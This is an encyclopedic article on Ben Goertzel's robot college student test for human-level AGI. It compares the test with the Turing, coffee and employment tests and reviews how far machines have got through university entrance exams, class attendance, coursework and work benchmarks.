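# Ben Goertzel's robot college student test for human-level AI

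## What did Goertzel propose, and why a university degree?

The robot college student test is a criterion for deciding when human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, proposed it in the magazine New Scientist in 2012. He would say that people had created an AGI once a robot could "enrol in a human university", "take classes in the same way as humans" and "get its degree". This wording is quoted from *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. Muehlhauser shortened Goertzel's sentence, marking his changes with brackets and an ellipsis. The version he quotes is one sentence long and includes no rules for running the test.

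Goertzel was near the centre of AGI research at the time. A profile from that July, IEET's *Consciousness and Thinking Machines* (2012), describes him as the main organiser of the AGI conference series and a co-founder of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. His day job was chief scientist at a Hong Kong firm that made financial predictions. He trained as a mathematician, and his CV (Goertzel, 2021) lists a bachelor's degree from Simon's Rock College in 1985 and a doctorate from Temple University in 1989. He left high school after the tenth grade to start the bachelor's degree.

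AGI means AI with humans' broad range of abilities, able to learn new kinds of task without engineers rebuilding it for each one. Goertzel told the South China Morning Post in an interview (*Hong Kong artificial intelligence pioneer on immortality, the age of robots*) that he had introduced the term about ten years earlier to distinguish AGI from "narrow" AI. (Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, writing about automated warfare, but it caught on only after Goertzel and Shane Legg took it up around 2002.) The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other game. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) add IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011 but missed a question about Chicago's airports that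 any American frequent flier could have answered. The researchers wrote that engineers would have to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, and compared this to operating on a person's brain before every new sort of task.

### Why the field wanted a test

Researchers agreed on that contrast but on little else. In the preface to their collection *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin admitted that general intelligence was "not a fully well-defined term", though they thought its meaning was clear enough to work with. Rohrer wrote more bluntly in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that people sometimes asked AGI researchers how they would know when they had succeeded, and that the researchers collectively had to answer that they didn't yet know.

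An operational definition avoids the difficulty by specifying what someone must observe for a term to apply, without explaining the deeper nature of the thing. A driving examiner, for example, needs no theory of driving skill to judge candidates by watching them drive. Muehlhauser wanted definitions of this kind to answer critics who held that AGI was too vague to discuss. He offered four, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty. The college test came third, after making coffee in a stranger's house and before doing the jobs that people do for pay.

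In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* still described the term as "frustratingly nebulous" and proposed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. Its method is to give an AI system the test batteries that psychologists use on people and convert the results into a score from 0% to 100%. A university degree is an older and much cruder way to certify similar abilities.

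Goertzel also defined intelligence, in the version MIRI quotes, as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". A thermostat doesn't qualify because its goal is simple. Deep Blue's goal was complex enough, but its environment, a board of 64 squares, was too simple. The limit on resources rules out a program that tries every possible plan until one works, since that would take more computation than anyone has in any complex environment.

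This definition lacks a scale, though Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one in 2007. In their measure, V(π, μ) is the total reward an agent π can expect to collect in an environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. The agent's intelligence is the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments whose total reward is finite and bounded, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds K(μ). Adams and colleagues raised a different objection, more relevant to a test set in a university. They argued that even if everyone accepted the mathematics, it would not address the "human-level" part of human-level AGI. People are not equally capable in all possible environments, because their intelligence is biased towards the class of environments in which it develops. Formalising that class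 remains largely an unsolved problem.

A university probably appealed as a test setting because people built it for people, it is full of complicated goals, and it had examiners long before anyone wanted to test a machine. A researcher can use it as a sample of human environments without first formalising what such environments have in common. Rohrer listed seven qualities of an ideal AGI benchmark, including breadth, specificity and low cost. A degree does well on breadth, but it is slow and expensive, and Goertzel's one-sentence proposal is far from specific.

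### Sending machines to school

In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing suggested that researchers might do better to simulate a child's mind and then teach it than to simulate an adult's. Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, argued in 2005 for "educable" systems, which would start with limited built-in abilities and learn from teachers to do any of thousands of human jobs. Both men saw education mainly as a way to build the machine.

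Schooling also became a way to measure an AI at the AGI Roadmap Workshop, which met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. Adams and eleven colleagues, including Goertzel, wrote up the results. They drew a chart of human cognitive development with two axes. One followed the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual growth, from the infant's grasping and crawling to the adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and tools around them. They placed seven scenarios on the chart, each a set of tasks in a stated environment, and several of these resemble schooling.

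The preschool scenario uses either a robot in a physical room or a software agent in a virtual one. The room has a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, objects to handle, balls to kick and a corner for acting out roles. The machine should show kinds of thinking similar to a child's, but it doesn't have to imitate a child exactly. In one task, a classic from child psychology, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Another task tests whether the machine learns to build a block pyramid faster when the teacher explains as well as demonstrates.

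In the reading scenario, the machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children. Even early picture books are hard, because they tell much of the story in the pictures. A reader has to recognise what a character is doing from one still picture and match that character to a name in the text. Later the machine must also read critically, looking for misinformation and judging why an author presented things in a certain way.

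The school scenario is the closest to Goertzel's later test. The machine joins a real high school class as an avatar, a simple animated figure in a virtual classroom shown on a big screen to everyone in the room. The teacher and the other students have avatars too. Monitoring equipment tracks who is speaking in the real classroom, what they say and what they point at, and translates this into symbols for the machine. If the equipment isn't good enough, hidden staff do this work, and the students are not supposed to know about them. The machine gets its textbooks in the same symbolic form. It therefore never has to interpret a video image, make out speech or keep its balance.

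Adams and colleagues removed these burdens deliberately, so that researchers could study higher abilities without waiting for better robots. The machine still has to start from basic concepts such as number, variable and function and learn to solve a textbook's problems with the techniques the book teaches, moving from simple problems to advanced ones and from one domain to the next. The evaluators assess how it approaches problems as well as its answers, using measures that educational psychologists developed for students who direct their own learning. They also survey its classmates to judge its social performance, and may check whether its presence helps or harms the other students' learning.

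None of the seven scenarios is set at a university. Goertzel's 2012 proposal extends the school scenario to the next stage of education and adds a body, which that scenario had left out. The degree was the end goal, and he planned to start with a robot that would learn as a small child does. In July 2013, Keay (2013), in *To create a robot with common sense, mimic a toddler*, pointed readers to a newer New Scientist piece about this work and to a crowdfunding campaign for the robot.

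### The four conditions

To enrol, an applicant has to choose a course, meet the entry requirements, register and turn up on the right days, all of which takes planning and a fair amount of reading. But the university also has to accept the applicant, and a rule against non-humans could keep out a machine however capable it was.

Most of the difficulty lies in taking classes "in the same way as humans". A student in a lecture connects what the lecturer says with what is on the board, notices when something doesn't follow, and asks about it. In a seminar, the student has to track what other people believe and judge when it is reasonable to interrupt. Adams and colleagues drew up a rough list of fourteen areas of human competence, including attention, social interaction, motivation and the modelling of oneself and others. A term of seminars would exercise most of them. The list also includes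 deferred gratification, as a part of motivation, and university study depends heavily on it.

To get the degree, the machine has to keep this up for years and pass every compulsory part. A brilliant result in one subject will not make up for a missing requirement in another. But the machine only has to pass. Many people graduate with middling marks, and Goertzel's sentence doesn't set a higher standard for a robot.

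The last condition is that the student be a robot, with a body through which it senses and acts. It must at least be able to find rooms, open doors and speak aloud. Depending on the subject, it may also need skilled hands, as in chemistry or sculpture, or little physical skill beyond getting to the seminar, as in philosophy.

### What the wording leaves open

Goertzel's sentence specifies neither a subject nor a university, so a team could choose the degree that best suited its machine. To avoid a similar problem in their own scenarios, Adams and colleagues advised testing in an arbitrary preschool, or with an arbitrary textbook, instead of one that everybody knew beforehand. The equivalent for Goertzel's test would be to draw the university and the subject by lot after the builders had finished.

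The sentence also doesn't limit what the machine may know on arrival. It couldn't reasonably exclude all prior knowledge, since human freshmen bring about eighteen years of life and schooling with them. But a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, reason and, when given tools, act on a computer) may already have read the course textbooks and many past exam papers. It might then earn the degree without learning anything from the teaching. That would count if "in the same way as humans" covers only attendance and coursework, but not if the phrase also covers learning, as in the school scenario.

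Another gap is how much human help the robot may receive. Adams and colleagues treated this in opposite ways. In the coffee test, the robot may question the householder, but nobody may help it physically. In the school scenario, hidden people may do all of the machine's seeing and hearing. Universities provide note-takers, scribes and laboratory assistants for students with disabilities, so a rule against all assistance would hold the robot to a standard that universities do not apply to people.

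The word "robot" suggests attending a campus rather than earning a degree online, but retellings have tended to omit it. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* describes "a machine" that enrolls and passes the same classes as people, without specifying that it take them in the same way. Two years after his proposal, Goertzel kept the robot in his survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). The survey gives the Turing test and a robot that can graduate "from elementary school or university" as examples of relatively straightforward measures of human-level AGI, and contrasts them with measures of partial progress, which he found more problematic. A robot that had finished sixth grade would know far less than a university graduate but would need nearly the same range of abilities, so breadth seems to have mattered more to him than advanced knowledge.

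A blog post for a book on virtual humans, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, has a longer list of tests that does include an online version. In its "On-Line Student Test", listed separately just before the robot college student test, an AGI takes an internet course as an ordinary student would. The list goes on to employment, then an artificial scientist and a Nobel Prize. The post credits such tests mainly to Muehlhauser, though his four do not include the online one. If the two student tests are separate, an online degree doesn't satisfy the robot version. This distinction matters because Robbins, in *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, argues that Anthropic's Claude can already ace any online course that students take in their own time with little human contact.

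### One degree, read strictly and leniently

A strict reader and a lenient reader of Goertzel's sentence would set up quite different tests using a four-year chemistry degree that has laboratory courses every year and a research project at the end.

| | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The robot applies in the usual way, for a subject its builders did not pick | Researchers obtain the course materials and run the course themselves |
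| Lectures | It sits in the room and relies on its own cameras and microphones | It receives slides, transcripts and textbooks as files |
| Prior knowledge | It starts with about what a school leaver knows and learns chemistry from the course | It may have read all the textbooks in advance |
| Laboratory | It weighs, pours and measures with its own hands, beside a lab partner | A technician follows its written instructions, or a simulation replaces the bench |
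| Help | Staff give it what they give other students | Staff may split up questions, prompt it and restart it |
| Result | The university awards the degree | The marks would have been high enough for one |

A titration shows how much the lenient and strict readings differ. In this exercise, a student adds one solution to another drop by drop until an indicator changes colour, then calculates an unknown concentration from the volume used. Under the lenient reading, a technician may give the machine the volume, leaving it only a short calculation and a written report. Under the strict reading, the machine has to clamp the burette, control the tap, spot the first lasting tinge of colour, and notice if its partner has filled the flask from the wrong bottle. If it adds too much solution, it has to start again before the session ends.

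In *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, Pimbblet and Morrell (2024) tried something close to the lenient version of the test on GPT-4, a 2023 model, using a whole British physics degree. They reworded questions, broke them into smaller parts, expanded the model's answers and coached it, an approach they called "maximal cheating". With this help, GPT-4 would have earned an upper second, the second-highest class of British honours degree, but it failed the compulsory laboratory work and the final project, which examiners assess orally. Even a very generous reading of the test therefore needs a rule for the parts of a degree that a student cannot complete in text.

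Goertzel's wording supports the strict column on several rows. He wrote "robot" and "enrol", and a machine that gets its lectures as files is not taking classes as people do. His wording doesn't settle what prior knowledge or outside help is allowed, so anyone who wanted to run the test would have to write those rules first.

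## How does it compare with the Turing, coffee and employment tests?

Muehlhauser's MIRI post includes three other tests. The Turing test is a conversation, the coffee test is a household chore, and the employment test covers most paid work. They differ most from Goertzel's test in how long they last and who judges them.

| Test | Body | Duration | Judge | Breadth | Learning during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
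| Turing | None in the text version | Often five minutes; Turing set no limit | A person who questions a machine and a human | Anything people can type about | Not required |
| Coffee | A mobile robot with hands | One visit | In effect, the householder | One chore, plus the conversation around it | Some: where things are and how this coffee machine works |
| Robot college student | A robot, with skilled hands for some subjects | Years | University examiners | One degree and the student life around it | Yes, on a strict reading |
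| Employment | Needed for physical jobs | Not stated | Not stated | Most paid work | Not required, though Nilsson favoured machines that people can teach |

### The Turing test

Turing's 1950 test starts as a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and then says which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) take this to mean that organisers have to run both games, because the man's success rate is the rate the machine must match.

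Most organisers have used a fixed percentage instead. One popular figure comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about the machines of 2000, not part of the criterion.

Muehlhauser chose a harder version of the Turing test, based on the Loebner Prize. This chatbot contest ran from 1991 to 2019 and offered $25,000 for a silver medal and $100,000 for gold. The organisers planned to set the exact rules for gold after a program won silver, but none did. Muehlhauser expected that a gold winner would have to fool half the judges in thirty minutes of free conversation, while also interpreting sound and images. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the gold medal also required a robot body, which would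 have brought it closer to Goertzel's test.

The best evidence of a pass is for the short text version of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version of the study, reports 1,023 games played by 284 psychology undergraduates and paid online volunteers. They played on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and the median game had only eight messages. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The rate fell to 36% when the researchers gave it background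 information and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, but gave it no character to play. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and those who took a gap in knowledge as a sign of a human were often right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The models did well by making mistakes as a person would, he said, but those mistakes would lose marks in a university exam.

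Several researchers have tested whether stricter rules change the result. Temtsin and colleagues ran both of Turing's games in supervised rooms at a New Zealand university, with no time limit. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. By Turing's standard, the machine therefore had to fool 57% of interrogators, but it fooled only 3%.

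Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but their data give this little support, since the length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator got it right. Jones and Bergen also repeated their experiment with compulsory fifteen-minute games. Interrogators still judged GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, to be the human 59% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same slangy character, went from 65% among online volunteers in the short games to 56% in the long ones, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The choice of model and its instructions probably mattered more, since GPT-4-Turbo was older and had been instructed to write formally.

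Incentives may also affect the result of a Turing test. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared a two-minute chat with a single partner to a five-minute game in which a tester talked to a human and an AI side by side. In the game, the tester and the human worked together to expose the AI, and both earned a bonus if they succeeded. An off-the-shelf language model passed the chat test but failed the game. The two tests differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The side-by-side format can't be enough by itself to make a model fail, because GPT-4.5 passed a test in that format.

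They would go further, with expert judges, audio and video, and real tasks such as building a website. Jones and Bergen suggest running tests for an hour or more and letting judges practise with feedback. All the games described here were in text, so they don't show whether a model could pass the thirty-minute audio-visual test that Muehlhauser had in mind.

### The coffee test

In a 2007 interview with PC World, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Adams and colleagues thought the task was hard enough to serve as a Turing test for robots, and wrote a protocol for it.

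The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, and go in only when invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot has to respond appropriately if it has the wrong door, nobody is home, or the householder doesn't want it there.

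Inside the house, the robot must find the kitchen, which may mean following someone or understanding a pointing hand, without bumping into furniture or pets. Then it has to find the coffee and the equipment, some of which may be incomplete, and work out how to use them. A drip pot still works without its top but a percolator doesn't, and the robot has to know this, work it out from physics, or have learned it from other kitchens. Finally, it makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. Muehlhauser's much shorter version in the MIRI post keeps the unfamiliar house and the search for the coffee but leaves out the doorstep and the serving.

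Adams and colleagues claimed that the coffee test would be "extremely difficult" to game. A team could load the robot with a database of every coffee maker on sale, but it couldn't afford to program the arm movements for each one in every possible kitchen, with every shape of cup and container. They argued that the only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That seems right for hand-written programs, but it is less clear for a robot trained on thousands of kitchens, which might cope with most new ones and still be useless at a chore like ironing.

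Demonstrations in prepared kitchens leave out nearly everything that makes the coffee test hard. In early 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a pod into a coffee machine and starting it, but the machine and the pod were right in front of the robot, and it had trained for that task. Physical Intelligence came closer in April 2025 with π0.5, a model that controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The robots did chores such as putting dishes in the sink, but they didn't have to persuade anyone to let them in, work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance or carry a hot drink to another room.

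Robot control has improved a lot since then, especially in autumn 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the top language model fully finished only one in ten, taking about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that if the pace since September held for another year, the top model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

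These are benchmark tasks, not visits to strangers' houses, so they can't settle whether a robot could pass today. Still, a system with that record would be unlikely to complete the whole protocol reliably, since one failed step can spoil the coffee. The Foresight Institute's post *AI*, written in the days of the PR2 research robot (around 2010), guessed that robots would become usable in a decade and skilful in another, which doesn't look far off.

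Playground's ranking also bears on whether general learning is the only economical route. The top two systems, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are general-purpose language models that control robots by writing code, and they beat every system designed specifically for robots. This may support Adams and colleagues, but both models score well above what their coding ability and general intelligence would predict, and Playground believes their developers have been training them specifically for robot use. Its public results can't confirm this.

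### The employment test

Nilsson proposed the employment test in a 2005 article in AI Magazine as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, including jobs outside the office. Nilsson's lecture slides comparing the two tests listed housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer among the sample occupations.

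Later in his article, Nilsson relaxed the employment test's condition. According to the MIRI post, he decided that machines need only be capable of automating the jobs, whether or not anyone had put them to work. This was partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The change also means that a capable machine still passes if a law or a trade union keeps it out of a job. Goertzel's test has no such allowance, because the robot must actually enrol and get its degree.

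Nilsson left open which jobs to test and how. Muehlhauser suggested a standard list of economically important jobs, with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. He admitted this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. But he thought an AGI, with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could train itself for all of them. Of the four tests, he leaned towards this one as a working definition.

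Nilsson also cared how a machine acquired its skills. In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he preferred educable systems to a series of special-purpose ones, but a machine doesn't have to be educable to pass his employment test. A large enough collection of narrow programs would pass if the examiner checked only whether the work got done. Such a collection would be less likely to pass a strict version of the college test, because the machine has to learn from the course.

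Several benchmarks now test AI on paid work, but only work that people do on computers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, and an expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In updated results, experts rated the top model's work as good as or better than the professional's about 74% of the time.

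On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the success rate is much lower. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of projects. The best system managed 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier. These results don't include the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

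Both benchmarks count wins and ties against a professional, so the gap between 74% and 15.8% probably comes mostly from the kind of work. *GDPval* tasks produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations, whereas the freelance projects include architecture, animation, audio and 3D design. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its crude prongs made it unprofessional. Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since success on the index doesn't fall as the projects take people longer.

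The choice of judge matters here as much as in the Turing test. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% that people gave. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was bare and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, and AI agents are still weakest at that sort of computer work.

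A high score on separate tasks doesn't show that a model can do a job, which also involves finding out what colleagues know and want. Epoch AI tried to test this more directly by giving models its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and having them gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models of October earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

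### Muehlhauser's order of difficulty

In the MIRI post, Muehlhauser ordered the tests as Turing, coffee, robot college student and employment. He hedged two of the three steps with "probably".

Goertzel was right about the start of the list if the short text version of the Turing test counts. Machines have since made progress on parts of several later tests at once instead of passing them one at a time. By 2026 they could match professionals at a good deal of desk work, which belongs to the employment test, and even the 2023 model in Pimbblet and Morrell's study could do much of the written work for a physics degree with help. Yet robots still failed most of the hardest physical tasks on Playground's benchmark. Much of the employment test, supposedly the hardest, has turned out to be easier for machines than the coffee test, supposedly the second-easiest.

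Muehlhauser's order makes more sense as a ranking of difficulty for people. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. A degree usually takes until the early twenties, and nobody can do every job. But a ten-year-old has spent ten years learning to see, grasp and pour, skills that have been hard to build into machines. Roboticists have known this pattern since the 1980s as Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who noted that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at perception and movement.

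However the technology develops, machines should pass the coffee test before the employment test. Adams and colleagues called the coffee test a special case of the employment test, and cleaners and waiters do similar things for pay every day. If Nilsson's "most jobs" includes that kind of work, machines can hardly pass his test while they still can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

A robot might pass the college test without being able to pass the coffee test, since some degrees require little manual skill. If the builders may choose the subject, the college test could therefore be passed first, contrary to Muehlhauser's order. If they have to accept whatever subject they draw, the robot may need the same manual skills as in the coffee test, plus several years of study.

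## How much of a student's work have machines done?

To earn a degree, a student has to be admitted, attend classes, hand in coursework, sit exams, do laboratory and group work, and keep going for several years. Machines have attempted nearly all of this, but different machines attempted different parts, and some had far more human help than others.

### Admission

In 2011, a year before Goertzel's proposal, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) set out to build an AI that could pass the entrance exams of the University of Tokyo, or Todai, by March 2022. The program, called the Todai Robot, had no body. NII also wanted the project to reunite areas of AI research that had split apart in the 1980s.

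In 2015 the program scored 511 out of 950 on a standard entrance exam, against a national average of 416. A year later it scored 525, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016), but the University of Tokyo required at least 80%, or 760 points. At 14 points a year, the program would have needed about 17 more years to reach that score, and it would still have had to pass the university's own exams.

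The team gave up the goal in November 2016. Noriko Arai, the project's director, told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was not good at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The program already had a large database of textbooks, so a lack of facts probably wasn't the main problem.

Large language models have since overcome this obstacle. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has tested ChatGPT on the national entrance exams every year since 2024. In the subjects that applicants to one of the university's humanities programmes usually take, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams*. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that ChatGPT's lowest subject score in 2026 was 90%, in Japanese.

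LifePrompt also tried the University of Tokyo's own 2026 exams, with teachers from Kawaijuku, a major cram school, marking the written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities. The best human candidates scored 453 and 434. ChatGPT got all 120 points in mathematics, up from 38 in LifePrompt's previous experiment. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI has since surpassed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 on the same science exam, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. The models produced the answers after people entered the questions.

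The University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted an AI system, Flynn, to its digital art programme in 2025. Two students on the programme had built Flynn and signed it up as an applicant, and it went through the usual portfolio, interview and suitability test. The head of the department, Liz Haas, said that no written rule required students to be human, because "nobody gave that a thought" (Min, 2025, *This AI successfully applied to become an art student at a university*).

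### Attendance

The first widely reported robot student was Bina48, a robot head that Hanson Robotics modelled on a living woman, Bina Aspen Rothblatt. In autumn 2017 it took a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. It had 31 human classmates, according to Axios's *This robot went to college* (2017).

Bina48 attended over Skype. Inside Higher Ed reports that it joined class discussions, gave a presentation with a student partner and debated the use of lethal and non-lethal weapons with students from West Point, the US military academy. A former mayor of the town judged that Bina48 and its classmates had won the debate. Bina48 also took part in the final exam, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

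The robot had a lot of preparation. VOA's *Can Someone With No Heart Know Love?* describes the "mindfile" its developers had given it, a store of as many of the real Bina's thoughts, opinions and memories as she could provide. The robot had spoken as a guest in William Barry's classes for several years before joining his course, and Barry worked with its developers to prepare it for college work.

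Reports differ on what Bina48 earned. Axios gives a grade of "superior quality", while Inside Higher Ed describes a certificate of participation signed by the provost. Both may be right, but a participation certificate is little evidence of the standard of someone's work. Barry said that Bina48 ended up learning "31 different versions of love", presumably one from each classmate, which sounds more like collecting definitions than studying philosophy. This didn't pass Goertzel's test, which requires a degree. It was a single course, taken by video link with a teacher who had helped to prepare the robot.

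Flynn had a more formal status. It started attending selected classes in March 2025, ahead of official enrolment that autumn. Its creators, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, built it from a language model, a synthetic voice, an image generator and a database for memory. Someone has to set it up on a laptop or tablet for each class. With a newer interface it can listen throughout, but it speaks only when somebody prompts it, because its creators worried that it would otherwise take over the conversation. It therefore doesn't have to judge when to speak, which is one of the harder parts of a seminar.

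Teachers said that Flynn would receive grades like any other student and could in theory earn a diploma, according to Wu's *Meet Flynn* (2025). But Kristler and Ratajczyk select from the images it generates and adjust its instructions and memory, so any grade would partly reflect their work. One lecturer called its artwork an "ongoing performance". Flynn was also an exhibit in Linz from August 2025 to February 2026, as a project of the artist collective Malpractice, according to Creative Austria's *BETWEEN CODE AND CARE* (2025). Flynn has no body, so even a diploma would not meet the test's "robot" condition.

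Xueba 01 is a physical robot, 1.75 metres tall and weighing 32 kilograms. The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted it in 2025 to a four-year doctoral programme in digital performance design. Wang (2025) reports in *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program* that the admission ceremony took place at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. NDTV mentions a virtual student ID and plans for classes, opera rehearsals and a dissertation.

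Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) describes training that is closer to a robotics project than to ordinary study. Engineers at a second university, which developed the robot, record professional performers with motion capture and turn the recordings into training data. A professor at the academy explains a character's background and motives, and the robot generates ideas for a performance. It could already "sing" pieces from three kinds of Chinese opera, but one of its supervisors said its movements were still not smooth.

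The coverage of Flynn and Xueba 01 is about admission, early classes and plans, so it can't show whether either has passed anything. Publicity can also make a machine look like a student when it isn't one. In a photo caption in *GS unveils humanoid robot as part of engineering education and research* (August 2026), the Statesboro Herald said people might see Georgia Southern University's new humanoid "going to class", but the university uses it as equipment for teaching and research.

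### Coursework and examinations

Researchers have measured written work much more carefully. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) gave ChatGPT the assessed work from AE 353, a required course on aerospace control systems for third-year aerospace engineering students at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The work came to about 115 items from autumn 2024, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects with written reports, and a final exam.

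The researchers imitated a student who wanted to do as little work as possible. They used the free version of ChatGPT, with GPT-4, and changed its answers only to meet formatting requirements. They entered some questions as screenshots and others as text with simplified mathematical notation. In a third approach, they first gave the model the relevant lecture notes. They also compared single attempts with repeated ones. On homework, the course software marked each answer right or wrong immediately, and they used this feedback to improve the next attempt.

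ChatGPT did best with the lecture notes and repeated attempts:

| Type of work | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both totals were a B. They are consistent with a weighting of 20% for homework, 50% for exams and 30% for projects, so ChatGPT's strong exam results made up for much of its poor project work.

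This was more help than the word "lazy" suggests. Someone had to pick the right notes for each question, ask for the project reports one section at a time, and follow up on the mathematics in the exams. When ChatGPT had only one attempt from a screenshot, its marks were about seven points lower on homework and four points lower on exams. Without the extra help, it might have earned less than a B, but it would still have passed.

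Its project code usually did the basic job but was weak at making the parts of a system work together, handling errors and running efficiently. Its reports described methods and results fairly well but justified design decisions less well. They also included advanced techniques from outside the course and very precise figures with nothing to support them.

The final exam reused many midterm problems with small changes, so Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave ChatGPT the midterm solutions first. This made almost no difference to its scores. The researchers suggest that the model was bad at using worked examples, but it was already scoring 86.5% on the written part and 97.4% on the automatically graded part, which left little room to improve.

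Results from other courses varied widely in those years. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT got 20 out of 100 in a solid mechanics course and 27 out of 100 on an exam about water distribution systems. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) covers 50 university courses. GPT-4 averaged 55.9% when the researchers simply asked it the questions, and 65.1% when they told it to reason step by step. On multiple-choice questions, it passed 68% of the courses when the pass mark was 60%, and 38% when it was 70%. Pimbblet and Morrell's physics trial, described earlier, covered a whole degree but relied on heavy coaching.

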